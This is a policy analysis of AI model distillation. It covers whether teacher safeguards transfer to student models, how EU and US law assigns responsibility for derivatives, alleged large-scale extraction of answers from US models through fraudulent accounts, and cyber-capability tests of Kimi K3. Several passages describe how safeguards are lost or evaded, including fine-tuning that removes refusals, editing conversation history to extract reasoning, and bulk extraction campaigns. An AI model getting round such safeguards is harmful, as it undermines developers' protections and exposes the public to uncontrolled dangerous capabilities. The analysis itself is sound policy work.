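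### Whether refusals carry over

A developer can deliberately use a teacher to pass on refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes this to repair a model that has lost its safeguards. On harmful requests, the student learns to match the probabilities of the original, safe model. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match those of the damaged model, which preserves the skill that fine-tuning added.

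A student can copy a teacher's refusals only if the developer sends the teacher harmful requests. A developer that wants the student to learn maths or medicine has no reason to send any, so the answers it collects will contain few refusals, if any. Tang and Yen found no consistent link between which teacher a student learned from and how often the student refused harmful requests, but this is weak evidence because the teachers refused about equally often.

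The student may also stop refusing harmful requests that it refused before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at the tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The template, the fixed wording placed around each training question, could make this worse. Qi and colleagues saw similar damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. The similarity is expected because distillation on written answers is a form of fine-tuning.

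R1's students are an example of how distillation can leave out a teacher's safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless in a final stage of reinforcement learning, but the reasoning answers in the students' training set came from a version of R1 before that stage. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. Five of the six also started from base models, which had not had the usual training to refuse. The sixth started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had been through its developer's full post-training.

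Some of a teacher's safeguards may run outside the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 gave safe responses 89.3 per cent of the time with DeepSeek's external filter and 35.0 per cent without it. Guo and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Distillation does not pass on an external filter, so the student's developer would have to build another.

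*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models measure whether the teacher's skills transferred, but not whether its safety properties did.

### Two parents, one of them counted

A distilled model usually derives from two others, a base model that supplied its starting weights and a teacher model that supplied the answers it was trained on. Under the EU's one-third rule, only the base model matters, because its training compute sets the limit.

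Suppose a firm downloads a 32-billion-parameter model that its developer pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes it once through 4 billion tokens of a larger model's answers, a dataset about the size of DeepSeek's. By the standard formula, the original training took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the fine-tuning took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

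The fine-tuning uses 0.022 per cent as much compute as the original training. Three passes through the data would raise that to 0.067 per cent. The firm would need 1,500 times its current fine-tuning compute to reach the one-third limit and become a provider.

Generating the answers also takes compute. Suppose the teacher uses 37 billion weights for each token, as R1 does, and the firm keeps one answer in four. The teacher then generates 16 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at two operations per weight for each token. The European Commission counts all of this compute towards the cumulative total for systemic risk if the answers stay private, but not towards the one-third test for a model of this class.

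| Use of compute | FLOP | One-third test | Total for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Sets the limit | Counts |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | Counts | Counts |
| Generating answers that stay private | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Does not count | Counts |
| Generating answers that are publicly accessible | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher (assumed figure) | 5 × 10²⁵ | Does not count | Does not count |

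Counting the private answers barely changes the total, which still rounds to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. For example, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found that some web pages in the pre-training data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though they had not added any on purpose.

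Excluding the teacher's training compute matters far more. If that compute counted, the student in the example would total more than five times the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines do not explain the exclusion, but there are good practical reasons for it. The owner of a closed teacher may not publish the model's training compute. Counting it could also put tiny students in the same class as their teachers, and R1's smallest student was plainly not among the most capable models of its time.

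However, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the teacher's training clearly did. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student outperformed the copy trained by reinforcement learning because R1's training had already done the compute-heavy exploration. A measure that leaves out the teacher's compute will tend to understate what a distilled student can do.

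The exclusion also affects who has to assess the student. If the current EU rules had applied in January 2025, DeepSeek would probably not have become the provider of the students it built from Qwen and Llama, because it used very little compute to modify other companies' models. Alibaba's and Meta's duties would have covered the models they released, and DeepSeek's would have covered R1. If DeepSeek had instead distilled R1 into a small model it had pre-trained itself, it would have been that model's provider from the start, as long as the model was large enough to count as general-purpose.

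## Did distillation spread frontier reasoning to other firms?

DeepSeek trained its small Qwen- and Llama-based models on outputs from its own R1 model. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of also training on outputs from closed American models without permission. The accused firms pre-train their own base models, so the provider is usually clear. The dispute is about how much of those models came from other companies' work, and whether distillation transferred dangerous capabilities without safeguards.

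The accusation combines four claims: the firms collected closed models' answers on a huge scale, they trained their own models on those answers, this training explains much of their progress, and safeguards were lost in the process. The evidence that firms collected answers is fairly good. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the answers helped, which matters most for policy.

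### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. OpenAI did not normally show these traces to customers.

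In a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using their models' answers to train R1's successor. Seetharaman and Arámburo quote a passage in which OpenAI linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek's employees. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood names Google and xAI as accusers too.

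According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, collects both sets of figures.

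The White House also made accusations. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo known as NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models in deliberate campaigns. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his July post on X, which alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, a model it had released six days earlier.

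The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), numbered AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and list the American models that each allegedly distilled, including 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot. They date the campaigns from at least late 2024 and think the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them.

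### The replies

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web, but Chinese officials have defended them. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published in July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that companies in both countries distil all the time. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that in September the ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it.

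In private, Chinese regulators took a softer line. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

DeepSeek's own statement, in the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, is narrower. Guo and colleagues deny deliberately adding the OpenAI answers that turned up in the base model's pre-training data. The advisory contradicts this denial by alleging that DeepSeek distilled American models to train both R1 and V3. Anthropic's accusation does not contradict the denial, because the company published it a year after R1's release and never tied the traffic to R1. Mahmood supports the charge by citing a DeepSeek paper that describes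 using external data, but such data need not come from an American model.

The Chinese complaint about double standards has some force. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, answered "Partly" when asked in court whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nvidia made its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo team used a mix of open and closed teacher models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

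However, using a model whose owner has published the weights is different from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to use one whose owner has refused access. Lambert would call the second practice jailbreaking or abuse, and objects to the term "distillation attack" because it makes an ordinary research technique sound criminal. SCSP also treats authorisation as the key distinction. Permission matters for the law and for fairness, but it does not affect what the student model learns.

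### Collecting answers at scale

Anthropic attributed the February traffic using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

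The firms differed greatly in volume. Lambert guesses that each exchange with Moonshot or MiniMax contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The totals below apply the same guess to all four firms.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, handling of politically sensitive questions |
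| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three firms that Anthropic named in February, accounted for less than 1 per cent of that month's total. The figures cover only traffic that Anthropic noticed on its own model, so they could leave out a lot.

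Outsiders can't check these accusations because the logs are private. Even SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusers, labels the counts as allegations by the provider. The accusations also aren't fully independent of each other. Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other labs and the authorities, and Kratsios promised to share intelligence with the companies, so several accusations could rest on the same evidence.

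The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that the limits are failing. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with cheaper Chinese models. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a ranking that put Z.AI's GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the whole campaign to American unease about China's advances, especially in open models.

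These motives are a good reason to doubt the companies' views on chip policy, but a weaker reason to doubt their counts, which are specific when the companies could have kept them vague. Several Chinese firms probably collected large numbers of answers from closed American models.

### From collecting to training

A firm can query a rival's model for reasons other than distillation, such as comparing it with its own products or doing ordinary work. The NSA, CISA and FBI also allege in their advisory that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may therefore have come from programmers writing code.

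Anthropic distinguishes distillation from ordinary use by the pattern of requests. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic also observed DeepSeek having Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which is useful for reinforcement learning. These observations are reasonable evidence of what the firms intended, but they don't show which answers ended up in which model.

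The most direct evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. A Reuters review carried by AsiaOne covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce non-Chinese training material for small Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

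These three papers show that Chinese researchers trained models on answers from American models and saw no need to hide it. But the projects are small, and none of the papers describes the training of a flagship model. In the documents reviewed, the government encourages companies to distil models, mainly to spread AI through manufacturing, but does not tell them to distil American ones.

Another sign of distillation is that some Chinese models claim to be Claude. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* attributes this to training them to predict text that Claude wrote. But a model could also have picked up the wrong name from web pages. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, Chinese researchers have also found that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. There are better tests for whether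 one model was distilled from another, but none of the public accusations relies mainly on them.

The advisory is less reliable on this point than its detail suggests. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for the updated versions of V3 it released later, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. These mistakes don't refute the accusation, but they make it hard to treat the lists as a record of what went into each model.

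### How much of the progress it explains

The US government has given different impressions of how much distillation helped other firms. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in April that the distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, and he called them a fragile foundation for a company to build on. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' development strategy. Both could be right, since a firm may depend on distillation and still produce models weaker than the originals. But the agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect the firms' effort and don't establish how much they gained.

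The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does mislead people who take it for the whole cost of developing a model, but DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already explained that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. With those included, the total would be higher than $5.6 million even if DeepSeek had never queried an American model.

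An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The article names none of the three and reports no measurements from either side.

In February, Lambert estimated the effect of distillation from the volume of data involved. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the 150 to 400 billion tokens he attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax together could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's team used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks one ten times larger would be reasonable. Even so, he does not consider distillation a crucial factor in these firms' abilities.

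Small volumes can matter more than this suggests. The models distilled from R1 learned to reason from 4.3 billion tokens, not much more than the upper estimate for DeepSeek's traffic with Claude. But those models started with little ability to reason at length, and DeepSeek had checked most of the answers they were trained on. A company that already has a strong reasoning model would probably gain far less from the same number of tokens. It might gain nothing, because researchers often find that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student model worse.

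Lambert says distillation is most useful early in post-training, when developers fine-tune a model on up to about a million good answers to give it a new habit or introduce it to a new field. He gives the example of a physics test on which American labs are far ahead. Developers then use extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model has to produce its own answers and can't use another model's instead. As they spend more on this stage, Lambert expects distillation to account for a smaller share of the final performance. A closed model could still grade the answers of the model being trained, but he thinks this would help only a little and that a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use.

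Developers can also distill from a different model. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller model often works better. If Moonshot could have got nearly the same result from an open-weight model, Claude's answers added little, even if Moonshot used a great many.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that these labs distill to get training data. China has no equivalent, he says, of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore use distillation as a shortcut, while labs inside large technology companies can draw on their parent companies' data. In his view, cutting off distillation would set some labs back until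 somebody built a data industry. Xu's division seems too simple now that Anthropic has attributed its largest distillation count to Alibaba, the kind of company he expected to need distillation least.

### The timing

The timing does not fit well with distillation explaining most of the catching up. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

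Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or around late 2024, when the alleged campaigns began. The gap grew during 2025, when the agencies think several firms were distilling heavily. SCSP read these values off a chart, and firms may have trained on American answers before anyone was looking for it. The gap might also have grown more without distillation. But if the campaigns had simply closed the gap, most of the narrowing would have come after they began, and SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

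The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Axios reported on 24 June that Anthropic had shut off all access to Fable 5 about two weeks earlier, after the US government put it under export controls. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Lambert thinks this was too soon for training on Fable's outputs to have had any effect. That may go slightly too far, since Olmo 3's entire post-training took about nine days and Moonshot could have added a late round of fine-tuning. But Moonshot must have built most of K3's abilities earlier, so Fable can hardly account for them.

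Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If that is true, some of K3's performance may come from having more computing power than outsiders assumed. Both allegations support the same policy, but the more the chips contributed to K3's performance, the less distillation is needed to explain it.

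### Kimi K3's skills and safeguards

A week after K3's release, two government institutes published tests of its hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

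| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

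K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests. The institutes had switched off the external safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare how often the models refuse. The tests covered only hacking, not biology or other dangerous subjects.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking scores fit with training on Claude's answers, though the assessment itself doesn't mention distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of it. K3 could then match Western models on ordinary tests but not on hacking tests.

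This is plausible, but the results would look much the same if Moonshot had not distilled anything. It might have trained K3 less on security or had less computing power. GLM-5.2 did worse than K3, but the agencies accuse its developer of distillation too, so comparing the two models doesn't help.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities can spread without them. If The Decoder is right, the danger would be smaller than this warning implies, because the teacher's safeguards partly protected against distillation by keeping the most dangerous answers out of the student's training set.

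Safeguards don't automatically carry over through distillation, but this is equally true when the model's owner permits it. Moonshot could still train its model to refuse requests or add a filter to its service. Kratsios's memo goes further and alleges that the campaigns let actors deliberately strip out protections. K3's test results can't show whether Moonshot removed refusals that K3 had picked up, tried to add refusals and failed, or never tried to add any.

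Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Once they were public, anyone could fine-tune away any refusals the model had, so the risk from a determined attacker depends mostly on how capable K3 is. For everyone else, Moonshot is responsible for the missing safeguards, whichever model supplied K3's training data.

### Separating distillation from other causes

The best evidence would come from a developer fine-tuning two copies of the same base model, one on a closed model's answers and the other on the best data it could get elsewhere, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. The developer would compare them only after that last stage, because an early advantage may disappear. If the alternative data included answers from an open-weight teacher, the comparison would show what the closed model in particular had added.

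Guo and colleagues came close to this when they compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 with a copy of the same Qwen model trained only with reinforcement learning. The distilled model's large lead shows how much a good teacher can help a fairly small model. We can't infer from it how much Claude helped Moonshot, because Moonshot was training a far larger model and had its own reinforcement learning.

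The accused firms are best placed to run the experiment but have little reason to publish the result. Their training records would be the next best evidence, if they listed the source of the data at each stage, the number of tokens, the computing power used, and the model's scores before and after. The EU already requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, which could help identify teacher models, but a list of sources would not show how much each one contributed.

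Outsiders could compare skills that a firm targeted with skills that it left alone. Suppose lab A sent a closed model a million coding questions but no biology questions, and its next model gained 20 points in coding and 12 in biology. Lab B had no access to the closed model, and its next model gained 14 and 11. The estimated effect of distillation on coding is

(20 − 12) − (14 − 11) = 5 points,

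or a quarter of lab A's gain in coding. Subtracting biology removes general improvements such as a better base model, and subtracting lab B's result removes whatever made coding improve faster everywhere. The estimate would be too low if coding answers also made the model better at biology, or if lab B was secretly distilling as well. It would be too high if lab A had hired more programmers at the same time.

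Anthropic may already have much of the data for such a study. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it knows which skills MiniMax asked about and when. It could give independent researchers the dates and subjects of the requests without publishing the answers. The researchers could then test whether MiniMax's models improved most in those skills.

Researchers could also study sudden losses of access. When Anthropic closes a group of accounts or withdraws a model, a firm that depends on answers from Anthropic's models should improve more slowly over the following months than one that doesn't. Researchers would need to know which firms had lost access and whether they had switched to another teacher model. They would also need estimates of each firm's computing power, since a new supply of chips could hide a slowdown and tighter export controls could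 cause one unrelated to distillation.

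## How US law treats derivatives and unauthorised distillation

American lawmakers have proposed federal measures against distillation without knowing how much it helped Chinese firms. Most of these measures target foreign companies that copy closed American models without permission. They would protect the developers' property and the US lead in AI, but hardly any would require someone to check whether a distilled model is dangerous. State laws require risk assessments for the largest models, but leave it unclear who must assess a version that someone else has modified.

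### California's vetoed bill

The clearest American rule on derivatives was in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

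Below that line, the result counted as a derivative and the original developer stayed responsible for it. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's summary of the July version, adds that derivatives included copies with other kinds of post-training changes. Developers could not release a covered model or a derivative if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

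Suppose Northgate trains a larger open-weight model called Sequoia, with a trillion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens. By the standard formula, that takes

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (35 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If Medway fine-tunes all of Sequoia's weights on its billion tokens of clinical text, it uses 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Medway would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold, so Northgate would have remained responsible for Medway's version under that bill. Medway would also fall far below the EU's one-third threshold, but the EU rule would not make Northgate responsible for Medway's version.

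An earlier draft used a proportional test like the EU's. It set the threshold at a quarter of the original compute and required the original developer to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had crossed it, according to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. For Sequoia, the threshold would have been 5.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

SB 1047 would have placed the duty on the party most likely to have expert testers, and a series of small modifications could not have removed it. However, Northgate can't control what strangers do with published weights. Because cheap fine-tuning removes refusals so reliably, Northgate would in effect have had to decide whether Sequoia was safe to release without them. Supporters could argue that developers should answer that question before an irreversible release, while opponents could reasonably fear that developers would stop publishing weights.

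The bill also would not have covered most distillation. It defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, so a student model trained from scratch on Sequoia's answers would not have counted. In his veto message, Newsom raised the related concern that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

### Whose compute counts

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed narrower laws. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the compute threshold. None of these laws explicitly makes the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies, as SB 1047 would have.

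California and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California total as cumulative.

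A developer's own later training therefore counts toward the threshold. If Northgate pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent another 2 × 10²⁵ on post-training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model. If Medway did the post-training instead, Northgate's total would stay at 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

It is less clear whether Northgate's 9 × 10²⁵ would count towards Medway's total. The definition includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out, and a "preceding foundation model" could belong to another company. If another company's training run does count, a hobbyist who trained a small adapter for Sequoia would become a frontier developer.

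The laws are probably best read as counting only each company's own compute. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Illinois's shorter definition also refers to a person who trains a frontier model using that much computing power. This reading spares hobbyists, but it also means that two companies could together train a model past 10²⁶ without either becoming a frontier developer.

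Illinois came close to dealing with derivatives explicitly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, included a clause under which the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of a version made by an "unaffiliated person". That person would count as the frontier developer if they met the definition for that version.

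That clause would have freed Northgate from responsibility for Medway's version. It would not have settled whether Northgate's compute counted as Medway's, because the same ambiguous threshold would still have applied to Medway. The engrossed bill, the text the Senate passed, omits the clause. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the final Act's threshold in much the same terms as the engrossed bill.

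### A fine-tuned model above the threshold

The duties of a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model such as Sequoia depend on how courts read the threshold and how much the firm earns. The table is based on the California law and the engrossed Illinois bill.

| Whose compute counts | Medway, with under $500 million in revenue | A large insurer, with over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the modifier's own | No duties as a frontier developer | No duties as a frontier developer |
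| The original developer's too | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Published safety framework, catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reports; in Illinois, annual audits from 2028 |

Medway's basic report would include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but would not need a risk assessment. So even if Medway inherited all of Northgate's compute, neither law would require it to check whether its fine-tuning had weakened Sequoia's refusals. The dispute over inherited compute affects safety testing only when a very large company modifies the model.

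If Northgate is a large frontier developer, its own assessment before releasing Sequoia's weights arguably has to cover what people could do with the model once its refusals have been removed. Both laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. After the fine-tuning experiments, Northgate could hardly call the loss of refusals unforeseeable.

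This is the best argument that current American law requires someone to assess derivatives. But Northgate would be assessing modifications in general, with no clear duty to examine Medway's version once it appeared. Northgate may also have no duty to report critical safety incidents involving Medway's version, because that duty covers a developer's own frontier models and Medway's version may not count as Northgate's.

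Congress could displace these state duties. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The commentary adds that the bill does not make this override depend on its own federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the states might still be unable to enforce theirs.

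### Distilled models in New York

The original RAISE Act went further than the other laws by naming distillation, as an article in the National Law Review notes. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore fall under the law even if its own training used far less than 10²⁶ operations.

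This was the most direct attempt in any of these laws to impose a safety duty on distilled models, and it applied whether or not the teacher model's owner had given permission. But it left a large gap because its main duties covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A small firm with one cheap distilled model would have been exempt from them.

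New York's RAISE Act probably no longer contains the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the amended definition as based on a foundation model and the computing power used to train it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brings the law closer to California's, which has no distillation clause. It also replaces the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue.

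If the amended definition also matches California's on modification, a firm that fine-tunes Sequoia in New York would face the same doubt about inherited compute. The revenue test would exempt most small firms from the heavier duties even if the distillation clause survived.

Without such a clause, a teacher model's training compute does not count towards the student's total. For example, DeepSeek-V3-Base's total is about one thirtieth of the state compute threshold, regardless of how much its training relied on other companies' models.

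### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

The owner of a closed model can restrict distillation through its terms of service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms contain similar bans on training competing models. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can close the customer's accounts or sue, though suing is difficult when the customer is abroad and signed up under a false name.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. A firm that buys saved conversations from a customer may never have accepted the terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying third-party conversations is harder to stop than direct attacks.

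Copyright does not bind such a buyer if the answers are purely machine-written, because that text is not protected. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author. A person who substantially edits an answer may own rights in the edits, but that person is usually the customer rather than the model's developer. OpenAI's terms also assign the company's rights in the output to the user. Copyright protects a particular expression, so it would not stop a student model from learning the method behind an answer.

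Computer-crime and trade-secret laws offer other routes, but Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says they are probably inadequate against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives two reasons: prosecutors struggle to reach suspects abroad, and a company alleging trade-secret theft would have trouble proving that particular answers produced a rival's capabilities. The lack of evidence on what distillation contributes therefore makes trade-secret claims harder to prove.

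In practice, companies rely heavily on technical enforcement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic announced in October. They stop users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning, detect patterns of bulk extraction, and cut the quotas of suspicious accounts. Anthropic reported that the defences reduced extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, but also lost it some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. The defences make copying harder, but Anthropic has no control over the safeguards of a student model that another firm has already trained.

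### The White House memo and H.R. 8283

In its April 2026 memo, NSTM-4, the White House commits to working with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish those responsible, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The White House also complains in the memo of stripped safeguards, but these actions do not include testing the resulting models.

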